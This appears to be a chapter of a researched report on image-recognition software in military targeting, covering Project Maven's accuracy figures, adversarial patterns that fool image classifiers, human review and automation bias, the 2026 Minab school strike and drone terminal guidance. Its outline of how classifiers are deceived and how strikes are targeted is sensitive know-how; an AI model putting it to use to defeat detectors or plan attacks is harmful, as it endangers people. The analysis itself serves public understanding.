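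Fang and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, on aerial images from two regions. Images from the first region had a box around every car, while images from the second were labeled only as containing a car or not. The program then generated new pictures of the second region, and the team labeled the cars in them using the program's internal maps of where it had drawn them. Detectors trained on these pictures scored 4% to 23% higher than detectors trained only on the first region.

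This is good evidence that synthetic images can help a detector move to a new region when the target is common. The method still needed real pictures of cars in the new region, and an agency looking for a missile launcher that nobody has photographed would have none. The agency would also struggle to check its results. Even if a network trained on synthetic images recognised 9 out of 10 real launchers, its true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

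The Missouri team rotated real images, which is easier but works less well for radar. When a vehicle turns, its radar shadow still points away from the sensor, and the bright points on it change. Rotating the image turns the shadow along with the vehicle and leaves the bright points the same.

### Patterns designed to mislead

An adversarial pattern is a change to an image, or to an object in it, designed to make a network give the wrong answer. In a digital test, the researcher alters the pixels directly. The calculation used to adjust a network's weights can also show which small changes to the pixels would increase its error. Each change may be too faint for a person to notice, but thousands of them together can change the network's answer. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* cites studies in which small changes to a vehicle's radar signature changed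 networks' answers.

Digital tests show that the weakness exists, but they give the attacker control that an enemy in the field rarely has. To alter the image file, the enemy would have to get into the computer system that holds it. Otherwise the enemy has to put the pattern on the object itself, and the pattern has to keep working as light, distance and viewing angle change.

Physical patterns can still fool a network at close range. *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets* retells an example in which a network correctly identified an apple with 85% confidence. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, the network classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The researchers had not tried to hide the label, and no person would have made the same mistake.

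A pattern covers far fewer pixels in an overhead image. At 0.3 m per pixel, a painted panel of one square metre covers only about 11, and finer detail blurs together. A low-flying drone records more detail, but its viewing angle keeps changing. Paint that alters a photograph may also not affect a thermal or radar image. Physical tests have therefore tended to show weaker and less consistent effects than digital ones.

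An enemy also seldom has a copy of the network, so it has to design the pattern on a substitute, and the pattern may not work on the original. Camouflage nets and decoys require no knowledge of the software, and they can also deceive the analyst who checks its results.

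## Project Maven's recognition record, 2017–2022

Since 2012, researchers had tested most networks on images collected in advance. From 2017 the Pentagon also ran such networks on live video from war zones, in Project Maven. After using the models in Somalia, it used them in Afghanistan, the Philippines and Ukraine, where the video showed terrain, weather and targets that were not in the training images.

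### Why the Pentagon wanted it

American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. At 30 frames a second, a single camera produces about 2.6 million frames a day. InsideHook's *Pentagon Enlisting AI to Analyze Drone Intel in Hunt for ISIS* describes analysts who searched hours of footage for anything abnormal and logged findings in spreadsheets. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) describes a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Slashdot's *Project Maven Brings AI To the Fight Against ISIS* quotes the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which reported that a team working around the clock could use only a fraction of one drone's data.

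Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed that neural networks should do the first search, much as NPIC had hoped the perceptron would. One of his colleagues paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video. In a demonstration, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a chosen object appeared. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reports that the demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, who approved the project in April 2017. A short demonstration can show that a model finds an object when it is there, but not how many false detections it would produce in a day of video of empty desert.

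Work wanted the software in use by the end of the year. Air Force General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, told Allen (2017) and others that he meant it as a pilot that would spread artificial intelligence through the department. Cukor, who ran it day to day, pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in active wars. According to *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from Manson's book on the project, he believed that only battlefield use could improve the software and teach soldiers to trust it.

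Cukor was right that a detector needs images from the place where it will work, but drones were already filming those places. In principle, the team could have tested its models on recordings before showing operators the results.

### Labelling the video

Manson told The Wire China that the team had access to several years of old drone video, stored in cupboards, but could not make it work with current systems. The team had to persuade military organisations to let it collect new footage, including video from helicopters.

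People then had to mark and name the objects in the images. The team first used volunteers from the armed services, whose labels were poor and inconsistent. Some volunteers became so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the images. The team then hired a series of companies, with mixed results. Manson says that labelling problems persist, and that NGA, which now oversees part of Maven, has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

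The Economist's review of her book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that a single model might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. At a minute per image, labelling them would take one person about 170 hours, or a month of work.

Labelling errors affect both training and testing. If a labeller misses a truck in a training image, training pushes the network to treat similar trucks as background. Missing one in a test image makes the score wrong. Suppose a video shows 100 trucks, of which the labellers marked 90, and the software finds 80, including 8 that the labellers missed. All 80 detections are correct, but those 8 are counted as false, so the measured precision is 90% instead of 100%.

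### The first deployment

The Project Maven team took its first models to Somalia in 2017. Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026) that the team chose Somalia because a failure there would upset few people and because someone on the project knew a commander there. The models had to run on older military computers without cloud computing, and they connected poorly with the existing systems.

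The models examined each frame of video separately, so the mark on an object flickered as a model recognised it in some frames and missed it in others. They also marked far too many objects. The operators found the flicker distracting, decided the software was useless and disconnected it.

Even a fairly high detection rate can produce this flicker. Suppose a model finds a vehicle in a random 80% of frames in video running at 30 frames a second. The mark then disappears about five times a second. A program that shows the mark whenever the vehicle was found in most of the last 30 frames would almost never lose it. Block IIA of the Tomahawk's scene matcher similarly improved by adding up the scores from several frames. But combining frames does not remove an error that they share, and a rock that looks like a car may look like one in every frame.

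Maven then sent someone who understood drone video to work alongside the operators. He encouraged them to try the software again and to adjust how it displayed its results. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

During a live raid, a model detected someone hiding in bushes whom no one watching had seen. This won over some of the project's own doubters, but Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models also labelled clouds as flying school buses. This may be because the models had earlier been trained on ordinary photographs, since "school bus" is a category in the ImageNet competition.

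### How could officials report 80%?

The public account was much more encouraging. *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), which Government Executive carried from its sister site Defense One, reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time a few days into the trials, and about 80% after a little over a week. It also described six updates to the model in about eight days.

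It is not certain that this was the Somali deployment. The article placed the trials in the Middle East, with video from a small ScanEagle drone, and CNAS's *The Pentagon is using AI to fight ISIS* (2017) also placed them in the campaign against Islamic State there. But Shanahan said the location had more scrub and fewer buildings than the Middle Eastern training video, as well as unfamiliar animals. That would fit Somalia, and officials may have disguised the location. If there were two deployments, the figures describe different places and may not conflict.

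If there was only one, the two figures most likely differ because they measure different things. Suppose the software puts a box around each of 100 real objects and names 80 of them correctly, but also puts 90 boxes around bushes, shadows and rocks.

| What is in the box | Boxes | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects | 100 | 80 (80%) |
| Bushes, shadows and rocks | 90 | 0 |
| All boxes | 190 | 80 (42%) |

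The software names real objects correctly 80% of the time, but 58% of the boxes it draws on the screen are wrong. Longer flights over empty scrub would raise the share of wrong boxes without changing the 80% figure.

The mix of objects could also raise the average. If 70 of the 100 real objects were buildings and the software identified 95% of them correctly, it could score 80% overall while identifying only 45% of the people and vehicles. Buildings are easier to identify because they are large and stay still, but the operators cared most about people and vehicles.

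The 80% figure may also reflect when it was measured, after repeated updates at one site. The published account does not define the measure or state whether the team tested the model on new footage. If the test footage closely resembled the footage used for the updates, the improvement would be weak evidence of how the model would perform at the next site. Shanahan described the first five days of a deployment as a period for refining the model. Analysts helped by correcting its mistakes, so anything they missed or mislabelled could have carried over into later versions.

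The team connected the models to Minotaur, a Navy and Marine Corps program that calculated the coordinates of an object on the screen and displayed it on a map. Analysts had been doing this by hand, so the connection helped them even if the models were not highly accurate.

### Afghanistan and the shepherd

In 2018 Maven spread to more than 60 sites, including at least eight in Afghanistan. The software mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings there, but it improved. Its use there also led to one of the best-known arguments in its favour.

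American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to spot him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers about 55 m in 40 seconds, so an earlier warning could prevent his death.

The comparison is limited because the team ran it after the event, on a video already known to contain a person whom the analyst had been slow to notice. The review also does not give the number of false detections in the same footage, and an operator whose screen is full of trees marked as people may take longer than a second to notice the real person. A fair test would time analysts with and without the software on many videos, including some with no people.

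Still, the cases of the shepherd and the man in the bushes show that an unreliable detector can help people. People miss things because they get tired or look at another part of the screen. Software has neither problem, so it can detect some of what they miss, even if it makes more mistakes overall.

### What happened when the models moved

Nearly all of the later figures come from Manson, who interviewed hundreds of people for her book and had earlier reported on Maven for Bloomberg. The Economist and Lawfare repeat her numbers without independently confirming them. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and the figures come without a test protocol that defines success or gives the number of images and the detection threshold. *Building the Tech Coalition*, a history of the software from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, omits details of the system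 on the grounds that publishing them would be inappropriate while it is in operational use.

Kraus wonders whether the military sometimes gave Manson a curated view. That worry is reasonable for the success stories, but less so for the figures below, which reflect poorly on the project. Some insiders also disliked Cukor or doubted the project, so some errors may make it look worse than it was.

| Place and condition | Reported success rate |
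|---|---|
| Afghanistan | About 70% |
| Philippines | 30% or lower |
| 18th Airborne Corps, tanks | About 60% |
| 18th Airborne Corps, tanks in snow | 30% |
| Ukraine, early 2022, before retraining | 10–30% |

#### From desert to jungle

The background behind people changed from dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan to thick green jungle in the Philippines. Such a change can disrupt a network's recognition of people even when they look the same. The edge filter described earlier has −1 in its left column and +1 in its right. Where ground with a brightness of 20 meets the left edge of a man whose clothes have a brightness of 12, the filter gives 3 × (12 − 20) = −24. If the background is foliage with a brightness of 8, it gives 3 × (12 − 8) = +12. This result is half as strong and has the opposite sign, so later layers that rely on the first pattern may not respond. The leaves also produce many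 edges of their own.

Manson told The Wire China that the objects were different as well as the background, so the figures cannot show how much of the loss was due to the jungle.

If "success rate" here meant precision, the ratio of correct to incorrect detections fell from 7:3 to 3:7, a factor of about 5.4. Having 5.4 times fewer people in view would produce that fall even if the software recognised each person equally well and made the same number of false detections. However, Manson says the models "couldn't recognize anything" in the Philippines, which suggests that recognition did get worse.

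Published tests make such a collapse believable. In the ATRNet-STAR radar tests, networks that scored about 96% in familiar conditions fell below 20% in new scenes. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga and Nijskens (2026) examined the problem for ready-made detectors and civilian training data. They compared six versions of YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, and two variants of DETR, another design, on new images of military vehicles, some of them small or partly hidden, and concluded that training on images from the military setting is still crucial. Maven's first models also used commercial technology, so its developers could not expect good performance without suitable military images.

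### A change of sensor angle

The Air Force test mentioned earlier, in which a recogniser was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence, was a similar failure. Major General Daniel Simpson did not identify the experimental program as part of Maven in his account.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes how the program first worked with one sensor's view of a single surface-to-surface missile, seen from an angle. It then received a different sensor's views of several missiles from almost directly overhead.

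The change of angle can transform a missile's outline. If a missile of length h stands upright, and the sensor is at an angle e above the horizon, the missile's apparent length is

apparent length = h × cos e

An upright missile 11 m long appears 9.5 m long from 30° above the horizon, but only 1.9 m long from 80°. A missile lying flat on its launcher still appears at full length from above, but the vehicle's wheels and sides are hidden. A network trained on side views may recognise little in either case.

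The test changed the sensor and the number of missiles as well as the angle, so the angle may not explain the whole failure. The angle could still explain much of it, because accuracy in the ATRNet-STAR tests fell to about 21% when only the depression angle changed, from 15° to 60°.

#### Why the confidence stayed high

Many networks calculate confidence by comparing the scores of the possible answers. With two answers, such as "missile" with a score of a and "not a missile" with a score of b, the usual formula is

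confidence in "missile" = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Here e is about 2.718. If a is 2.2 higher than b, the confidence is 90%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores and does not measure how closely the new image resembles the training images. An unfamiliar view can therefore produce a confident answer if some part of it raises one score above the other.

Simpson said that the overconfidence was not the algorithm's fault, because the Air Force had given it the wrong training data. That is a fair explanation of the 25% accuracy, but it does not fully excuse the 90% confidence. Better data would make unfamiliar views rarer, but users will always meet some that the developers did not foresee. If the recogniser cannot signal that a view is unfamiliar, users get no warning that its answer may be wrong.

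The data are also hard to get. Defense One points out that developers of self-driving cars can film pedestrians from many angles, but the military cannot easily do the same with Chinese or Russian missiles. It may have many overhead images of a target and very few from other angles.

Simpson put the accuracy at "maybe about 25 percent", and Defense One does not report how many images the figure was based on. The case is good evidence that a recogniser can be wrong while reporting high confidence, but it does not show how often this happens with military recognisers.

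### Soldiers against software

In 2020 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing whether the Maven Smart System, a software platform that displays the models' detections alongside other intelligence, could help with targeting. In February 2024 Bloomberg published the best-known comparison between Maven and people, which came from the corps' soldiers. According to Nordot's retelling, soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, but Maven's rate fell to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84% and 60% figures for "objects" in general, and adds that the training data emphasised deserts.

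Neither account gives a comparable human figure for snow. People also find snow-covered tanks harder to identify, so the gap between people and software in snow could be larger or smaller than the 24 points in the main comparison. That comparison also leaves out false alarms, so it could miss a large difference in reliability. In the Army's tests in the 1990s, software detected as many vehicles as people did but produced 35 times as many false alarms.

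Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had struggled to judge its models, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The corps's figures provide one, but outsiders cannot tell how well it applies to other work without seeing the images and knowing how much time was allowed.

The Maven team also argued that the comparison was unfair, because software could search areas far too large for people to search, and people could then check what it found. Suppose analysts have time to examine only a tenth of the available images and find 84% of the tanks in them. They have then found 8.4% of all the tanks. Software that searches every image and finds 60% of the tanks finds about seven times as many.

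Software can also find tanks that people have missed. If people miss 16% of tanks, software misses 40%, and their misses are unrelated, only 6.4% escape both. If the software detects only 30%, as in snow, 11.2% escape both. The true gain would be smaller, because a tank under a camouflage net is hard for both to see.

Both calculations assume that analysts can check the software's detections and keep all the correct ones. How well they can do this depends on the number of false alarms, and the only published figure for Maven's false alarm rate comes from Ukraine.

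### Ukraine

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps sent people to Europe to help set up a targeting cell. During the war, Maven's models struggled to recognise tanks and could not recognise objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

The models also could not distinguish tanks that had lost their turrets from intact ones, so they could not assess battle damage. This is difficult in satellite images because, at 0.5 m per pixel, a turret 2.5 m across covers only about 20 of the roughly 100 pixels that a tank fills. A network will not learn that those 20 pixels matter unless its training images include wrecks labelled as wrecks, and the Pentagon had trained these models mostly on images of places where Russian tanks were not being destroyed in large numbers.

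#### Retraining in wartime

The Americans redirected satellites to collect more images, including some of the long column of Russian vehicles on the road to Kyiv. They then asked Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers for better models, and the companies retrained some overnight. Detection scores began to recover, though Manson gives no final figure. In The Wire China she stresses that this took time, which a military may not have in the opening days of a war.

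Images of a tank column are quick to collect but vary little, because the vehicles stand in a line on a road, in the same season and often in the same light. A model trained on them could learn to rely on the road or the line, as the NRO's launcher network relied on roads, and then miss a single tank in a forest in summer. Testing the model on other pictures of the column would not reveal the problem. There is no evidence that this happened, and later images from elsewhere would have reduced the risk.

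*Point, click, destroy* reports that the team narrowed more than 1,500 models down to two dozen, under 2%, for use in Ukraine in 2021–22. This shows that few of the existing models suited a new war. The rest had not necessarily failed, since the 1,500 may have included old versions, competing models from different companies, and models for other sensors or targets.

#### Ten false detections per square kilometre

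Long after its deployment in Ukraine, Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, the higher of the two in the earlier search example, fewer than one detection in 300 was a tank. SAIP's published false-detection rate was a hundred times lower, but its developers measured it with radar over only 30 square kilometres of clutter. A fair comparison would also need Maven's detection rate at the same threshold.

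Yet Maven was useful in Ukraine. By May 2022 the corps was often sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name chosen to avoid calling them targets. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

A detector with so many false alarms may still help when analysts can use other intelligence to narrow the search. The Maven Smart System also takes in such intelligence, including intercepted signals. Suppose an intercept narrows the search to 2 square kilometres containing six rocket launchers. At a detection rate of 60%, the software finds three or four of them and makes 20 false detections. Precision is only about 15%, but an analyst who spends 30 seconds on each detection can finish in 12 minutes, compared with about 84 hours for the earlier search of 1,000 square kilometres.

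The number of points sent therefore measures the combined work of analysts, intercepts, satellites and software, just as the Tomahawk's hit rate in 1991 measured the whole missile, not just its scene matcher. It does not show how many of the 267 points were real targets, or how many of those the analysts would have found without the models.

### Chinese ships and sea spray

After Ukraine, the Maven team tried to collect images before it needed them. In 2023 it began a large effort to gather pictures of Chinese vessels, and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. The team also wanted data from the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft for a separate model to hunt submarines, but found that the aircraft's hard drives were wiped after every mission. The Navy resisted, but the team eventually obtained the data and added hundreds of thousands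 of other inputs from ships, ports and buoys.

Manson told The Wire China that accuracy in recognizing ships was still not where anyone would want it to be, despite the enormous amount of data. Ships should be easier to recognize than tanks, since a destroyer is far larger and the sea should be an easier background than a jungle or a town. But some of the models run on video from drone boats with a single camera, and a drop of spray on the lens can make the software lose track of a ship. A second camera might fix that problem, which more pictures of Chinese ships would not solve.

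## From detection to strike: human confirmation and recent wars

Cukor wanted to link Maven's detections directly to weapons. He imagined a digital map on which an officer could click a white dot, take its coordinates and aim at it. Bateman and Manson describe this as a kind of Google Earth for war, which Google was meant to build. When Google did not renew its contract, Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company, and the result was the Maven Smart System. It now takes in about 179 data streams, and every US combatant command has it.

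### The path from a detection to a weapon

CSET outlines how soldiers use the system. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. Software marks possible targets in satellite, drone or radar images.
2. An intelligence analyst looks at each marked image and confirms or rejects the detection.
3. The staff fix the target's position on the ground.
4. Officers remove anything they may not lawfully attack and put the rest in order of priority.
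5. They pair each target with a unit that can reach it and a suitable munition.
6. The request goes up the chain of command, and the unit fires if the commander approves.
7. Analysts examine new images to judge the damage, and the system stores their assessment.

Before Maven, staff did most of this by hand, and the Army officers who coordinate artillery had no easy access to satellite images.

The third step can go wrong even when the first two are right. Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher from 30° off the vertical, and the terrain data put the hillside 30 m too low. By the formula used earlier for displaced roofs, the calculated position is off by 30 × tan 30°, or about 17 m. A satellite-guided rocket flies to the coordinates it receives and does not correct this error. An old image can also give the wrong position, since a truck moving at 30 km/h travels 5 km in ten minutes.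 When an analyst correctly confirms in the second step that the object is a rocket launcher, this does not check the terrain height or whether the launcher is still there.

### Scarlet Dragon

The 18th Airborne Corps developed the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simple simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. At least 21 companies took part. Developers worked in 90-day cycles timed to the exercises, so they could improve a program that failed in one exercise before the next. Soldiers once noticed that a change in the weather had degraded an algorithm, and they worked with its developers to make it handle such changes better.

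In the best-known result, reported by CSET, the corps used about 20 staff to match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 American invasion of Iraq. That cell, widely considered the most efficient in US military history, had the support of more than 2,000 staff.

A hundredfold saving is plausible for work that was largely moving data between systems that did not connect. But the Iraq cell worked against an enemy who was hiding and shooting back, while the corps was attacking practice targets. The figure of 20 also leaves out the companies' engineers. And it measures only efficiency, which was how the corps' commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project. By that measure, a cell that quickly approved the wrong targets would look just as good.

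Army leaders hope to go much further and make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. For a cell of 20 people, that allows 72 seconds of one person's time per decision. If only five of them examine images, each has 18 seconds per decision. The searchers in the Missouri study of Chinese missile sites worked much faster, but such sites are large, and nobody had to decide whether to attack them.

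### Points of interest for Ukraine

The corps first used the system in a real war in 2022, when it began passing "points of interest" to Ukraine. According to Kraus, each one often included a possible target's elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. On the busiest day the corps passed 267 of them, about one every five and a half minutes. The targets became easier to strike after the United States supplied HIMARS, a truck-mounted launcher for satellite-guided rockets. Manson told Bateman that the Ukrainians sometimes acted within seconds of the Americans finding something.

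The Ukrainians decided whether to fire, so each target in principle had a second check. The value of that check depends on what they looked at. A Ukrainian drone sent to the spot could show that a vehicle had left or was a decoy, but an officer who saw only the American coordinates could do little more than trust them. An interval of seconds is too short to send a drone that is not already overhead.

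### What does a human check catch?

One officer told Manson that he agreed with the algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Such speed could be a sign of careless approval, or of good work if other intelligence had already narrowed the search and nearly every detection was right. A supervisor could find out which by mixing known false detections into the stream and counting how many the officer accepted.

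That number matters a great deal. In the earlier search example, the software found 32 tanks and produced either 100 or 10,000 false detections. The table assumes the analyst accepts 95% of the real tanks.

| False detections shown | Share the analyst wrongly accepts | Tanks accepted | False detections accepted | Precision after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 100 | 30% | 30 | 30 | 50% |
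| 10,000 | 5% | 30 | 500 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 30 | 10 | 75% |

An analyst who accepts one in 20 false detections does well in the first row and terribly in the third. People can be far more accurate when the target is distinctive. The novices in the Missouri study reviewed more than 2,000 false candidates and on average accepted fewer than one, but tanks under trees would be much harder to identify.

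#### Experiments on checking

Psychologists have studied several ways such checks fail. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An analyst who rejects false detections all day may therefore start to reject real tanks as well.

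The opposite error is to trust the machine too much. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that warned them of problems. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the problems it missed, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer gave wrong advice, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. These percentages may not apply to trained analysts looking at images.

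Time pressure strengthens this reliance. Stephen Rice and colleagues (2008), in *Automation Dependency and Performance Gains Under Time Pressure*, found that people who were short of time agreed with an automated aid more often, and that this improved their results when the aid was reliable. Agreeing with a machine makes sense if the machine is right more often than the person would be in the time available. But an analyst cannot easily tell when the machine is no longer more accurate, for example because snow has fallen.

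Training may reduce over-reliance on AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with the help of a recommendation. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, while those with the least experience were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. However, the participants were members of the public and were not under pressure from a commander to answer.

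#### When the two do better together

The Missouri study is the clearest case in which people and software together outperformed either alone. The network saved the searchers days of work, and the searchers removed its many false detections. Maven's detection of the man in the bushes was a smaller success of the same kind, because a person could verify it.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong moments. In the 18th Airborne Corps' comparison, soldiers identified tanks more accurately than Maven did, which suggests that a human check on tank detections is worth having. If the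 software overtakes people, the same check could lower accuracy.

People who only check a system's detections cannot find the targets it missed, and the image may not show everything they need to know about a correctly detected object. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians because the people watching the video believed that a man's car was carrying explosives. Kraus reports that Maven played no part in the strike, and that one member of its team later argued that the victims would have lived if Google's resistance had not delayed the project. Software that pointed out other people near the car might have made the crew hesitate, but correctly labelling the car would not have changed what they believed about its driver.

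### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Manson says American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 6,000 in the first ten days. By 27 March, when her interview appeared, Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, had put the total at 7,800.

The first day's figure amounts to one target every 86 seconds. People may have had longer than that to check each target, because many can work in parallel and planners can prepare fixed targets long before a war. There is much less time to check launchers and other targets that move. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. That speed is harmless for searching a database but not for deciding whether a building is a barracks, so it matters which processes he meant.

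Public accounts give only an outline of how image recognition contributed. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, said that AI tools generated points of interest to help analysts narrow down what to look at, and did not make targeting decisions, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran War Provides a Large-Scale Test For AI-Assisted Warfare* (2026). These tools included the Maven Smart System, which included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Manson says that language models sped up the work that led to a decision but did not find targets in images. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

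The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* goes further and credits Claude with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The accounts could be consistent if the model selected targets from existing lists. It is unclear how many targets were first detected in images, so the pace of the strikes is not evidence that image recognition had become more accurate.

#### The school in Minab

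On the first day, a Tomahawk missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Revolutionary Guards, and its building had once been inside the base. A wall separating the school from the base appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times.

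In preliminary findings, US investigators held the United States responsible and pointed to outdated intelligence, according to a New York Times report cited by The Jerusalem Post. People briefed on the findings told CNN that Central Command had derived the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school. The missile's guidance could not have corrected such an error.

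According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official target database. Other people reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

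The New York Times reported that the imagery used was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, several years after the wall went up. If both dates are right, the images should have shown that the building was no longer part of the base, so their age cannot be the whole explanation. An analyst who trusted the database entry could easily have looked at such an image and seen what he expected.

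Time pressure is also an incomplete explanation, because the wrong entry went uncorrected through several reviews before the war. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a campaign, but it is not publicly known whether staff vetted this target.

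#### Was AI to blame?

Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were at fault, because people had supplied the outdated data. Ihor Matviyuk, whose Ukrainian company Aero Center builds partly autonomous drones, told Military Times much the same, though he has no inside knowledge of the strike. However, a Bloomberg investigation found that the Pentagon's investigators had identified over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery (reported in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

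These explanations are compatible. Outdated data could have put the building on a list, and trust in the software that processed the list could have discouraged anyone from checking the building again. But "over-reliance on AI" might refer to image recognition, to a language model that ranked targets, or to the whole platform, and only the first would be evidence of how well software analyzes images.

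A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a somewhat different account in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. The mission concluded that this went beyond negligence to recklessness, because those responsible knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The intelligence about a commander could explain why the building was a priority, and the old database entry could explain why nobody recognised it as a school.

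Cooper defended the choice of target more directly, telling Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. The UN mission found no evidence of military use of the school. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote in March that nobody had presented evidence of a military objective in or near the grounds, and that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

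The cause remains unsettled. By mid-October the Pentagon had not released its report, and sources told Bloomberg that officials intended to hold it until after the November elections. The published evidence is strong that outdated information contributed, but it leaves open whether image recognition mistook the school for something else.

Better image recognition might not have helped, since software that reported a building would have been correct. The school's website and social media accounts were clearer evidence of the building's use than images of its roof. Some targeting experts now propose that software compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person for review. This check could catch a school that those sources list, but it would miss any others, and the absence of a warning could make an analyst more confident than the evidence justifies.

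Even less is known about a strike in Lamerd on the same day. The UN mission found that the strike hit a sports centre and killed or injured 22 civilians, and it held the United States responsible. Hindustan Times' *US strike on Minab school, anti-govt protest crackdown* reports that the mission identified the weapons as Precision Strike Missiles, which scattered tungsten pellets over the area. Central Command said in March that it had launched no strikes into the city that day. Nothing published so far connects the strike to recognition software.

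### Recognition on board drones in Ukraine

In these cases people chose the target before launch. Ukraine and Russia have also put image software on the weapon itself, mainly to deal with radio jamming. Manson estimates that each country will produce about four million drones in 2026. Most small attack drones depend on a pilot who watches their video over a radio link. The link often fails close to the target, where jammers are strongest and the drone flies so low that trees or hills block the signal.

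Suppose a drone flying at 100 km/h loses its link 300 m from a vehicle. It needs about 11 more seconds to arrive. If the vehicle is moving at 10 km/h, it travels 30 m in that time, so a drone that keeps flying straight will miss.

Terminal guidance takes over for these last seconds. The pilot places a box around the target, and the software stores that patch of the image. In each new frame it searches nearby for the best match, much as the Tomahawk's scene matcher did with the ground, and steers to keep the match in the centre. The pilot has already decided that the object is a tank, so the software only has to track it, which is much easier than recognising it.

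Distance limits how early the pilot can do this. If the camera is 640 pixels wide and has a 90° field of view, a tank 7 m long seen side-on at a distance of r metres is about

length in pixels = 2,240 / r

That gives 4 pixels at 500 m, 7 at 300 m and 22 at 100 m. At 500 m there is hardly any pattern to follow. As the drone approaches, the tank grows fivefold in the image, so the software must keep updating its stored patch. If a branch or a puff of smoke covers part of the tank during an update, the software stores it as part of the patch, and the box can drift onto the trees.

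#### Hit rates

The most widely quoted figures come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute. She wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engaged their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, a unit would need fewer than two drones per success instead of five to ten.

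An improvement is plausible where jamming is the main cause of failure. Its size is less certain because these are field estimates, not results from a trial comparing similar pilots and targets with and without the software. Units may also save the better drones for clear weather and visible targets. Much of the benefit comes from no longer needing the radio link, which both sides also achieve by trailing a long optical fibre behind the drone. The fibre keeps the pilot in control to the end and requires no image recognition, but it limits the drone's range and can snag.

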